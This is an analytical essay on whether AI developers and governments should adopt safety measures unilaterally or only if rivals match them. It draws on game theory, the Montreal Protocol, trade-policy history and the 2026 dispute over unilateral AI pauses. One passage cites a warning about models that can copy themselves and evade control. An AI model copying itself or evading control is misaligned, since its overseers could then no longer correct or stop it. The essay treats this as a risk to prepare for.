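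Companies have asked for different amounts of protection. Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had sought a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief said OpenAI needed no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

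The furthest-advanced proposal would let AI companies share information about certain threats, which is much narrower than letting them agree to slow down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the bill, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, as covering loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take the companies' data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final version of the defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

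Regulators seem more willing to offer guidance than an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the biggest companies from newcomers. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any company with a concern, and the department was considering new guidance. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many thought guidance would help.

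Caution is justified because companies can also collude to be less careful. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The same article quotes a former Justice Department official, David Lawrence, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition. No court seems to have tested his argument on AI. A company that wants to agree on a slowdown could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would probably sue. The letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, but asking for one would show that the company had done more than complain about the law.

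### Telling a condition from a pretext

Some actors set a condition because they don't want to act. Motives are hard to observe, but four questions help identify these cases. Is the condition specific enough for the rival to know what to do? Could the rival meet it? Does it have a date? Has the actor prepared to do its own part?

A company that says "we'd test for longer if everyone else did" fails all four conditions. It would pass if it named the rival and the tests, set a deadline, such as 1 March, and had already hired the testers. Preparation is the hardest to fake because the company has to spend money before anyone has agreed.

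The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it. It did not require any particular country to ratify, whereas the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it.

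Countries also had a commercial reason to join. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them, so staying out meant losing more suppliers and customers as membership grew. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them with the cost. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

| | Specific? | Achievable? | Dated? | Prepared? |
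|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd-Hagel resolution | Partly: commitments, but no amounts | Not under the Kyoto mandate | Yes: the same compliance period | No promise to act if others did |
| EU's 30% offer | No: "comparable" effort | Possibly | Loosely: a target for 2020 | Partly: a 20% cut under way |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes: a count and a share | Yes | Yes | Yes: a schedule of cuts |

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because of its design, but the United States also had little reason to hold back cuts that would greatly benefit it even if it acted alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates that the country would gain about $3.6 trillion from the treaty and about $1.4 trillion from making the same cuts alone. For the Kyoto Protocol, he cites an estimated net loss to the United States of more than $300 billion.

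The tests can also give the wrong answer in individual cases. The EU's condition was vague but looks sincere, since the 20% cut was already under way. The Senate's condition was more specific but led to nothing. Some of its sponsors may have meant it as an honest negotiating position, and one of them, Robert Byrd, later complained that people were using the resolution as an excuse for abandoning the problem.

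### Harm that nobody can undo

Delay is most dangerous when a later agreement can't repair what happened in the meantime. In the earlier calculation, a company with a stand-alone value of 1 got 3.96 by waiting and 2.0 by testing immediately. Suppose that delaying the tests also adds a small risk of a permanent loss of 100. Once that risk passes about 2%, waiting becomes the worse choice, even if the company is right about its leverage over the rival.

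Waiting for a rival does more harm when the results can't be undone. If two companies take an extra year to agree on a format for incident reports, they can usually rewrite the old reports. A company can also withdraw or repair a faulty model that runs only on its own computers, provided the model hasn't already done serious damage. But it can't recall a stolen copy, and no agreement will bring back people who die in an attack. Much of the carbon dioxide that countries emit while they negotiate will also go on warming the planet for centuries.

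A government shouldn't make a safety measure conditional on the event the measure is meant to prevent. The Harrises expect Washington and Beijing to negotiate only after an AI disaster, and Jeremie Harris gives the example of a month-long blackout that kills two million people. Wagman warns that governments that wait until a model can copy itself and evade control may be too late to intervene. Even if the Harrises are right about when serious talks will begin, negotiators will need a way to check compliance as soon as talks start, and either government can begin building one now.

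## Going first so that others follow

In the earlier calculation, f, the chance that a rival follows an example, was fixed. But a company can sometimes raise f by acting first, because doing so may change what the rival believes or what the rival's staff and customers expect of it.

### How an example can move a rival

Going first can reassure a rival that would hold back if it thought others would too. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, imagines a country close to building superintelligence. The country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects its rival to rush, it has good reason to rush too, since winning means a lower risk and a better outcome if people survive. But if it expects the rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which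 may be more than any benefit of winning could justify.

This is a stag hunt, so a government that keeps insisting its rival will race may help cause the race. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if they are right, each government still has to be convinced that the other agrees. Carlsmith adds that reassurance is useless against a rival that doesn't believe in the danger, because that rival will rush whatever anyone else does.

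A first move can also show that a safety measure is affordable. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next big training run by at least six weeks, its shares rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the announcement, but rivals could still see that investors hadn't panicked.

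Staff and customers can push a company to copy a careful rival or to race ahead of it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts drew more than 100 million views. Within days, several company heads said AI development needed to slow down. The timing suggests his resignation influenced them, but they had other reasons to worry, including the attack on Hugging Face in July. Rodriguez describes the opposite pressure in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, its investors and the best researchers.

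A first mover is also easier to follow if it has already worked out the details. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Sam Altman called Anthropic's embedded evaluators a "great idea" when he promised to match them. A rival can copy an arrangement with badges, laptops and a contract much more easily than a general promise to be careful. But embedding evaluators requires little sacrifice, so Altman's quick answer doesn't show that OpenAI would have copied a slowdown.

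### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood designed a procedure for going first during the Cold War, which he set out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. It works roughly like this:

1. A government announces that it is starting a series of steps to reduce tension.
2. It describes each step in advance, gives a date, and invites the other side to reciprocate in some way, without demanding a particular response.
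3. It takes the step on that date, even if the other side has promised nothing.
4. It chooses steps that the other side can check and that leave its own defences, including its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, intact.
5. If there is no response, it continues with further small steps for some time.
6. If the other side reciprocates, it takes larger steps. If the other side tries to take advantage, it resists just firmly enough to restore the previous position, then returns to the series.

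Letting the rival choose its own response avoids much of the haggling over what counts as a match. The government keeps making concessions even if the rival doesn't respond, because a hostile rival will probably see the first one as a trick or a sign of weakness, and may need to see several before it changes its mind. People often cite President Kennedy's 1963 pause in atmospheric nuclear tests as a real example of this strategy. Laboratory experiments also gave Osgood some support, although the participants had very little to lose. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed them in 1978 and found that people tended to cooperate more when the other player announced a concession and then made it.

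### Tit-for-tat

The political scientist Robert Axelrod found that a much less patient strategy can also do well. Around 1980 he invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Anatol Rapoport's entry, *tit-for-tat*, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. It won the first tournament against 14 other programs, one of which moved at random, and then won a second with more than 60 entries. Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any match, but it scores well with many different partners.

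Axelrod's payoffs show why cooperating first can be a good bet. Each player gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round. These are the average totals for a player choosing between tit-for-tat and permanent defection:

| | Opponent plays tit-for-tat | Opponent always defects |
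|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Opening with cooperation loses 1 point against a hostile opponent and gains 16 against one that reciprocates, so it is worth doing if more than about 6% of opponents reciprocate.

Tit-for-tat has much worse odds in a race for a decisive prize because one lost round can settle the race, as Han and colleagues found for their own version of the strategy. It also works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, or seems to, they take turns punishing each other until another mistake stops them. Osgood's approach is more robust because a government that gets a bad response still returns to making small concessions.

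### When a concession is convincing

The rival may also wonder whether a concession is a trick. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a later book, the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when a concession should reassure the rival. In his account, the rival can't tell whether it faces a trustworthy state, which would rather return its cooperation than exploit it, or an untrustworthy one, which would rather exploit it. A concession reassures the rival only to the extent that an untrustworthy state would not have made it. International relations scholars call such a concession a *costly signal*.

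In the stag hunt from earlier, company B holds back if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose B's estimate starts at 30%, and A then makes a concession that every trustworthy company would make. If every untrustworthy company would make it too, B's estimate stays at 30%. If half of them would, the estimate rises to 46%, which is still too low for B to hold back. If only a fifth would, it rises to 68% and B holds back.

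Requiring a greater sacrifice doesn't necessarily deter untrustworthy companies from making the concession. With the payoffs used earlier, a trustworthy company gains 1 by reassuring B, because it gets 3 from mutual restraint instead of 2 from a mutual race. An untrustworthy company gains 2, because it can race against a restrained B and get 4. It would give up more to win B's trust than a trustworthy company would, so B can't tell the two apart just by seeing a company burn money.

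Going first works when the concession would hurt an untrustworthy actor more than an honest one. In Kydd's model, an early act of cooperation can meet this condition because an untrustworthy state that cooperates gives up a chance to exploit its rival. The concession has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state won't make it just to look honest, but small enough that an honest state will risk it. Accepting embedded evaluators might be such a concession, provided they can see everything that matters, because they are a minor nuisance to an honest company but could expose one that is secretly racing.

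Public statements usually fail to show that a developer is sincere. In June 2026 Anthropic talked about having the option of a pause. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed this as a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*. Tech Trenches objects to the November delay partly because nobody outside Anthropic could see either the original date or the new one. It is also hard for one measure to show both that rivals could bear to slow down and that the developer is sincere. If a delay does Anthropic no harm, rivals learn that they could delay too, but they learn much less about whether Anthropic would slow down when it hurt.

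### Reassuring a rival that fears defeat

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these ideas to the danger of a preventive war. If China or Russia came to believe that AI would soon let the United States threaten its survival, it might attack first. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States demonstrate *restraint*, meaning a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI makes that easy. This doesn't require the United States to slow AI development or rivals to promise the same in return; the hope is only that they won't attack.

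Such a promise is hard to make credible. Patell and Guest describe a *power shift problem*, in which a penalty large enough to deter the United States today might look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. An aggressive government could behave well until then. They also describe a *type shift problem*, in which a rival trusts the current American government, but the next one may want different things, or the same leaders may change once they have overwhelming power. A public vow would help only a little, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

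They consider *foreclosure guarantees*, measures that would make an attack on other countries' survival very difficult or impossible, but the more effective ones may depend on technology that doesn't exist. The proposal looks more practical when rivals are unsure what AI will do. Suppose a rival sees an even chance that such dominance is possible, an even chance that the United States would then achieve it, and an even chance that it would then use it, which makes the danger one in eight. If American restraint halved only the last of these chances, the danger would fall to one in sixteen, which might be enough to make war look like the worse option. A rival that expected to catch up eventually would need reassurance only until then.

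The United States would go first for its own safety, although some Americans would call that an undue concession. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

### When a good example backfires

In *Global Environmental Problems: The Effects of Unilateral Actions Taken by One Country* (1991), the economist Michael Hoel showed that setting an example can be counterproductive. In an invented example of his argument, two identical countries both benefit from any cut in pollution. Each country values the next unit of cuts at 12 minus the total both have already cut, and its own next unit costs it the number of units it is already cutting.

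| | A cuts | B cuts | Total | A's net benefit | B's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| Agreement to cut equally | 5 | 5 | 10 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| A commits to 6 alone | 6 | 3 | 9 | 49.5 | 63 |

When A sets an example, B cuts less, because further cuts are now worth less to it. This undoes half of A's extra effort. A's example also makes B harder to bargain with. B would have accepted equal cuts of 5 before, but now it would refuse them because it gets 63 without an agreement. Even if A kept cutting 6 and asked B for 5, B would get only 59. If equal cuts were the only deal both countries' voters would accept, A's example would have reduced the total cut from 10 to 9, so pollution would be higher than if A had waited.

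In Hoel's model, countries can negotiate over any combination of emissions cuts, and one country cutting first can either lower or raise total emissions, depending on the countries' costs and benefits. His result assumes that they know each other's interests, that a first move doesn't change either side's preferences or technology, and that they can't compensate each other with money. If they could, they would choose the cuts that were best for both together and use a payment to divide the gains.

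These assumptions rule out most of the ways going first is supposed to help. B can't learn that A is trustworthy or that cuts are cheaper than it thought. One actor's cut also makes the other's less valuable, which needn't be true of AI. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If B halves its own risk, the chance that there is no catastrophe rises by 4.5 percentage points. If A had already eliminated its risk, the same precaution would add 5 points, so B would have slightly more reason to take it.

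Hoel's point about bargaining is harder to answer. A company that has permanently adopted a precaution can no longer offer it in exchange for anything. To keep that bargaining power, a company could adopt the precaution for a limited time and offer to continue if rivals adopt it too.

### A trial that ends if nobody follows

A *reversible first step* is a measure that an actor takes for a limited time and withdraws if rivals don't follow. Suppose the trial costs e if nobody matches it. With u as the measure's value without a match and m as the extra value of a match, as before, the trial is worth

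f × (u + m) − (1 − f) × e

In the hard case from earlier, u is −2 and m is 10. Suppose a short trial means a loss of 0.2. A permanent measure is better than dropping the idea only if f is above 20%, while a trial is better as long as f is above about 2.4%.

| Chance that the rival follows (f) | Permanent measure | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.8 | −0.04 |
| 5% | −1.5 | 0.21 |
| 10% | −1.0 | 0.62 |
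| 25% | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 3.08 |

A trial isn't always better than waiting. The influential company in the earlier example could get 2.88 by making an offer without running a trial first, so a trial is the better choice only if it has at least a 38% chance of being followed. But a company can also run a trial and make an offer at the same time, which is worth doing if the trial makes the offer more believable without lowering the 40% chance that the rival accepts.

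The formula assumes that the company can return to where it was, which may not be true. Engineers who want to build the most capable models may leave for a rival during the pause, and customers who switch may not come back. An early pause may also use up a lead that would have been more useful later. If such losses raise e from 0.2 to 1, the trial needs an 11% chance of success. If they raise it to 2, the trial is no better than a permanent measure.

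How much of its lead a company recovers depends on what it suspends. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. On this estimate, limits on American computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying only the release of finished models would shrink it less, since followers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

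However, a trial that requires little sacrifice may be less persuasive. A company that keeps training while it delays releases hasn't shown that it would give up any progress. The small sacrifice is part of the reason the 2.4% threshold is so low, but it also means that a rival that reasons as Kydd suggests may learn very little from the trial.

### The dispute over stopping alone

Scott Alexander had played down the demand for a unilateral pause in a dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. By the autumn of 2026, he thought enough people wanted one that he published a long argument against it, "Against SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA in a November 2026 reply. It covers people who say that worried companies must stop, worried employees must quit and worried countries must restrict AI, whatever their rivals do,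 and who have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

Alexander divides the possible strategies into Plan A and Plan C. Plan A, which he supports, is to work for a global pause. If that fails, Plan C is for companies that take safety seriously to try to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. According to Zvi, Alexander's case against SURA rests on several premises.

Alexander's first argument is that a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. Zvi agrees and considers this Alexander's strongest point.

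Alexander also thinks that stopping unilaterally would ruin Plan C, because the careful companies and employees would leave the race to careless ones. Zvi agrees that this would happen if all the careful ones left. He thinks the effect of a few more resignations or a somewhat slower company is unclear, but expects that reasonable versions of these steps would help even Plan C.

The next claim is that SURA harms Plan A as well. Zvi thinks the opposite is more likely, because people who quit and raise the alarm draw attention to the danger. The response to Coxon's resignation supports his point about attention, but drawing attention falls far short of achieving a global pause.

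Alexander argues that SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of other beliefs, such as that making AI safe is close to hopeless, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing wastes valuable time, or that quitting helps bring about a pause. Zvi is unsure how hopeless safety is but has a good deal of sympathy for the other three beliefs. He rejects the excuse that someone else will build a dangerous AI anyway, and adds that SURA could still be right for reasons Alexander doesn't list.

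Plan C's chance of success matters more for the practical question than the other points of disagreement. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of survival, compared with 75% under Plan C. A campaign that lowered Plan C's chance of success by one percentage point would then have to raise the chance of a global pause by about 4.5 points to be worth it. If Plan C offered only a 10% chance of survival, an increase of about one point would be enough. Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C had at least a 90% chance of working. Habryka found it extremely wild to expect one side to solve the problem alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. People who disagree this much about Plan C will disagree about SURA even if they agree about everything else.

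Plan C may also work poorly if rivals adopt it too. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, judges a strategy partly by what would happen if everyone followed it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that Plan C is in practice the same as the openly nationalistic case for winning the race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up so that they can do good later. Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down without falling behind. A company can do this only for as long as its lead lasts, so if everyone races to get a lead, perhaps nobody will have much time to slow down.

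In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that Alexander chose to attack a weak version of the proposal, and says Alexander admits it late in the post. In Irving's version, one leading company stops its capability research, moves staff to safety work and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if nobody follows. (Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work during its own delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).) The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and then work with others to adapt it. This first step is reversible, so Alexander's complaint about having no plan if the race continues doesn't apply to it.

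Irving also argues that a company won't always agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an unconditional one. Under a conditional pause, the company gives up nothing until its rivals act, but it has to promise to stop training on the strength of ambiguous evidence about what those rivals are doing and how they would respond. Irving says companies don't tend to act on such evidence. To pause unconditionally, a company only has to instruct its own staff.

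This is a fair point about starting a pause, but Irving's company would face similar evidence when deciding whether to resume. A rival might have stopped its largest training run while continuing smaller experiments, or announced a pause that nobody could check. The company could avoid this judgement by fixing an end date in advance, but then a rival could wait for the pause to end.

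## What trade policy shows

Governments have argued for two centuries about whether to cut tariffs alone or hold out for cuts in return, so trade offers a much longer record than AI does. A country that keeps a tariff as a bargaining chip is acting roughly like an AI company that delays testing until a rival agrees to test too. The useful questions in each case below are what the government gained by holding back, what it could have gained by going first, and what harm the delay did.

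### Britain opens its grain market

Britain's Corn Laws taxed imported grain at a rate that varied with the price of grain. Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, put the average rate at about 28% in the decades before Parliament voted for repeal in 1846.

Economists had argued for years about whether Britain should open its market alone. Nassau Senior wanted Britain to admit foreign goods whatever other countries did. Robert Torrens thought this would make Britain poorer. If Britain bought more foreign grain, it would have to sell more cloth to pay for it. Foreigners would take the extra cloth only at a lower price, while grain sellers could charge more. Britain's *terms of trade*, the quantity of imports it gets for a given quantity of exports, would get worse, and the loss might outweigh the benefit of cheaper food. If other countries cut their own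 tariffs too, they would buy more British goods and keep their price up.

According to The Spectator's *Colonel Torrens and Mr. Senior* (1843), which took Torrens's side, he wanted to abolish duties on industrial raw materials and trade freely with the colonies straight away. Only the remaining duties on foreign goods would depend on reciprocity. Anthropic's safety policy similarly lists some things the company will do whatever its rivals do and others it won't do alone.

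He was largely right about the terms of trade. Irwin (1988), in *Welfare Effects of British Free Trade*, estimated that cutting tariffs alone would have made Britain worse off, and that foreign tariff cuts could easily have turned the loss into a gain. Irwin's later study with Chepeliev finds a much smaller effect. In their model of the British economy, repeal raises the price foreigners charge for grain by 6–9%, so British buyers get only part of the tariff cut. Britain's terms of trade worsen by about 2%, and the country as a whole is 0.1–0.3% worse off. If they assume that Britain had much less influence over world prices, the country gains 0.6%.

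Within the country, repealing the Corn Laws amounts to a transfer from rich to poor. The best-paid tenth of the population loses 1.4%, largely because land rents fall, and everyone else gains 0.3–0.6%. Keeping the laws as a bargaining chip would therefore have left most people worse off every year, even though the country as a whole would have lost almost nothing.

Britain had won very little by holding back, partly because it hadn't really been offering to lower its grain duties in exchange for concessions. In a passage that The Spectator reprinted, Torrens said that Lord Sydenham, as head of the Board of Trade, had concluded that the German states would lower their tariffs on British manufactures if Britain lower its duties on corn and timber. Sydenham's cabinet colleagues refused to lower those duties. Torrens was criticizing the Whigs, so his account may be too neat, but if it is right,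 Britain could have obtained lower German tariffs in exchange for lower duties and chose not to.

Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, gave up on bargaining. He told the House of Commons in January 1846 that he had "no guarantee" that other countries would follow Britain's example, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He said Britain was tired of failed treaty talks and would act in its own interests rather than keep its duties high to punish foreigners. He admitted that some countries had raised their duties after earlier British cuts, but said the value of British exports had still risen by more than £10 million. He expected other countries to follow eventually, and quoted the American Treasury Secretary, Robert Walker, who had called on the United States to follow England's lead. Congress cut American tariffs that summer, although Walker's party had its own reasons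 for wanting to.

Evidence that Peel's example worked elsewhere varies by country. In *How much trade liberalization was there in the world before and after Cobden-Chevalier?*, Tena-Junguito, Lampe and Tâmega collected tariffs on manufactured goods in 41 countries and colonies, excluding Britain. The trade-weighted average fell from 49% to 31% between 1846 and 1860. The cuts came mainly from poorer countries. In Latin America, for example, the average fell from 50.5% in 1846 to 30.8% in 1863. But these governments had domestic reasons for changing their tariffs, chiefly the need for revenue, so the timing alone can't show that they were copying Britain.

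The rich countries of continental Europe, whose markets British manufacturers wanted most, barely changed their tariffs for 14 years. Then in 1860 Britain and France signed the Cobden-Chevalier treaty, and the average tariff in those countries fell from 23.3% in 1859 to 10.6% in 1863. Part of this fall came from higher prices, because many duties were fixed sums per yard or per pound, and the American Civil War had raised the price of cotton, which made those duties a smaller percentage of its value. Even so, tariffs changed more in the three years after the treaty than in the 14 years when Britain had only set an example.

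The treaty also led to others. Its *most-favoured-nation clause* entitled each partner to any better terms the other later gave another country. Other European countries feared that their exporters would face higher duties than their competitors did, so they hurried to sign treaties of their own. (The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on countries that stayed out.) The trade treaties had little effect outside Europe, and tariffs in the United States and Latin America rose after 1860.

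After Britain repealed the Corn Laws, it still had duties on wine, silk, leather goods and other products that it could cut in return for French tariff cuts. An actor that goes first on one measure can keep others to bargain with, which partly answers Hoel's worry that setting a good example weakens a country's negotiating position.

### Bargaining after 1930

The strongest case for holding out comes from the United States in the 1930s. The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 raised American duties that were already high, and several trading partners raised theirs in response. *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, O'Rourke and Wandschneider, 2022) estimates that American exports to retaliating countries fell by about 30%.

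Congress could have repealed the tariffs unilaterally, as Parliament had done. Instead it passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which let the president cut any duty by up to half in exchange for foreign concessions, without asking Congress to approve each deal. By 1945 the United States had signed 32 agreements with 27 countries. These became the model for GATT, the world trade agreement of 1947.

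The delegation of power mattered because it made the American offer believable. Around 1900 an American envoy, John Kasson, negotiated a set of reciprocal tariff treaties that the Senate never ratified. After 1934 a foreign government that made a concession could expect the American one in return. The Byrd-Hagel resolution on climate change gave foreign governments no such assurance.

Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger explain why this kind of bargaining suits large countries in *An Economic Theory of GATT* (1999). When such a country removes a tariff, its economy becomes more efficient, but it loses the lower prices that the tariff had forced foreign sellers to accept, and its trading partners gain what it loses. Suppose that for each of two large countries the efficiency gain is worth 2 and the worse prices cost 3. These invented numbers give country A's result compared with both keeping their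 tariffs:

| | B keeps its tariff | B cuts its tariff |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its tariff | 0 | 3 |
| A cuts its tariff | −1 | 2 |

If country A cuts its tariffs alone, it gains 2 in efficiency but loses 3 because world prices move against it. If both countries cut, the price effects cancel out and each keeps the efficiency gain of 2. Bagwell and Staiger define reciprocity as a set of tariff changes that raises a country's imports and exports by equal value at existing world prices. They show that such changes leave world prices unchanged, so neither side gains at the other's expense. A small country can't move world prices, so it gets the efficiency gain of 2 even if it cuts alone.

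Critics object that politicians hardly ever mention the terms of trade and instead talk about getting their exporters into foreign markets. Bagwell and Staiger reply that these are two descriptions of the same thing, because a tariff that shuts foreign goods out also lowers the price those goods can fetch. Some evidence supports their view. In *Optimal Tariffs and Market Power* (2008), Broda, Limão and Weinstein found that countries that hadn't yet joined the World Trade Organization set tariffs about nine percentage points higher on the goods where they had more power over foreign prices.

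The table shows a prisoner's dilemma, so each side would be tempted to let the other cut first and then keep its own tariff. GATT dealt with this by allowing a country to withdraw concessions of equal value if its partner went back on a deal. That works fairly well for tariffs, because governments publish them and can raise them again within weeks. Two AI companies that agreed to slow down would find it harder to detect a breach or to undo the lead it gave the company that cheated.

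### Cutting tariffs without waiting

Most developing countries that have opened their markets since the 1980s did so without waiting for a trade deal. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects 2005* reports that their average tariff fell by 21 percentage points between 1983 and 2003. Unilateral reforms accounted for 66% of the reduction, or about 14 points. The Uruguay Round of world trade talks accounted for 25%, and regional agreements for about 10%. Argentina, Brazil, China and India reformed mainly to make their own economies more productive.

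Some of these cuts were not entirely unilateral. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank often made loans conditional on trade reform, and China was negotiating to join the world trading system for most of the period. So two-thirds is probably too high an estimate of the share of cuts that governments made without outside inducement. But they weren't waiting for their rivals to cut by the same amount, and they were right not to. WTO members opened another set of talks, the Doha Round, in 2001 and never completed it, so a government that had made its tariff cuts conditional on a Doha agreement would still not have made them.

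These countries could also keep their bargaining power. WTO members negotiate mostly over *bound* tariffs, the rates they promise not to exceed, and a government may charge less than its bound rate. India's bound rates average around 50%, roughly three times what it usually charges. It can lower a tariff today for its own benefit and still ask for something in return for a promise to keep it low. Similarly, an AI company could start its extra testing now and still ask rivals for something in return for a binding promise to continue.

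The economist Jagdish Bhagwati defended this approach in *Going Alone* (2002), a collection of studies he edited. He thought it best for countries to open their markets together, but if the others refuse, a country should usually open its market anyway. The others may follow later, when they see it prosper or when their own politics change. He called this *sequential reciprocity*. It can take a long time, as Britain's richest neighbours took 14 years to follow.

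Economists have also modelled how one country's opening to trade might change politics in another. In *Reciprocated Unilateralism in Trade Policy* (2005), Pravin Krishna and Devashish Mitra start with a country whose import-competing industries lobby for tariffs, while its exporters haven't found it worthwhile to organise. When a trading partner opens its market, exporting becomes more profitable, which gives the exporters enough at stake to form a lobby. They push for lower tariffs at home because protection draws workers and capital away from export industries, and their country cuts its tariffs without any negotiation.

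*A Theory of Trade Policy Leadership* (2001), by Daniel Coates and Rodney Ludema, models trade negotiations in which lobbies in the other country may block an agreement. If a large country cuts some of its tariffs beforehand, less depends on the agreement, so its opponents have less reason to fight it and it is more likely to pass. This can justify an early cut even for a country large enough to lose from it in the short run.

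Both models give the opposite result from Hoel's model of pollution, in which one side's early cut leads the other to do less. They differ because opening a market benefits some people in the rival country, who then want their own government to open up as well. If an AI company slows down, some people at its rival may find it easier to argue for caution, but the rival's sales staff will see a chance to win customers. An AI company that hopes its rival will follow therefore needs to know who at the rival would benefit from following and how much influence they have.

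### Threats

A government can also threaten to raise a barrier instead of offering to lower one. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government restrict imports from a country whose trade practices it considers unfair. Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied 72 Section 301 cases in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (1994) and judged about half successful.

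They counted a case as a success if the United States at least partly achieved its negotiating objectives, even if the other country changed only one of two disputed rules or American exports didn't rise. Some of the countries might also have changed their rules without a threat. The success rate was higher after 1985, when Washington pursued cases more aggressively, and threats worked better against countries that depended on the American market. A rate of about half is above the 40% chance that the company in the earlier example gave its offer, but it includes partial successes, and the United States could threaten to close an exceptionally large market.

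President Trump used the same kind of pressure on a much larger scale. In April 2025 he announced "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10% on almost every country. The formula didn't use foreign tariffs, though the name suggested that a country could escape by cutting its own. For most countries with higher rates, the administration divided the American trade deficit in goods with that country by American imports from it, then halved the result. If the United States bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $50 billion, the tariff was 25%.

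This made the matching condition very hard to meet. Israel abolished its last tariffs on American goods the day before the announcement but still got a 17% tariff. Vietnam offered to remove its tariffs, but a White House adviser said that wouldn't be enough.

The American tariff threat won concessions. The European Union had offered to abolish tariffs on industrial goods if the United States did too. In August 2025 the EU agreed to drop its own industrial tariffs while accepting a 15% American tariff on most of its exports, and it suspended its planned retaliation. Japan and South Korea also accepted 15% and promised large investments in the United States. Judged only by what its partners gave up, the United States did better than it would have by accepting the European offer.

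China retaliated instead. Within days the American tariff on Chinese goods had reached 145% and the Chinese tariff on American goods 125%. China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and can't easily buy elsewhere. In May the two governments cut their new tariffs to 30% and 10% for a trial period, and in the autumn a further truce eased both the tariffs and the rare-earth controls. China was probably able to resist because, like Flanders with its wool market, it had something its opponent wanted.

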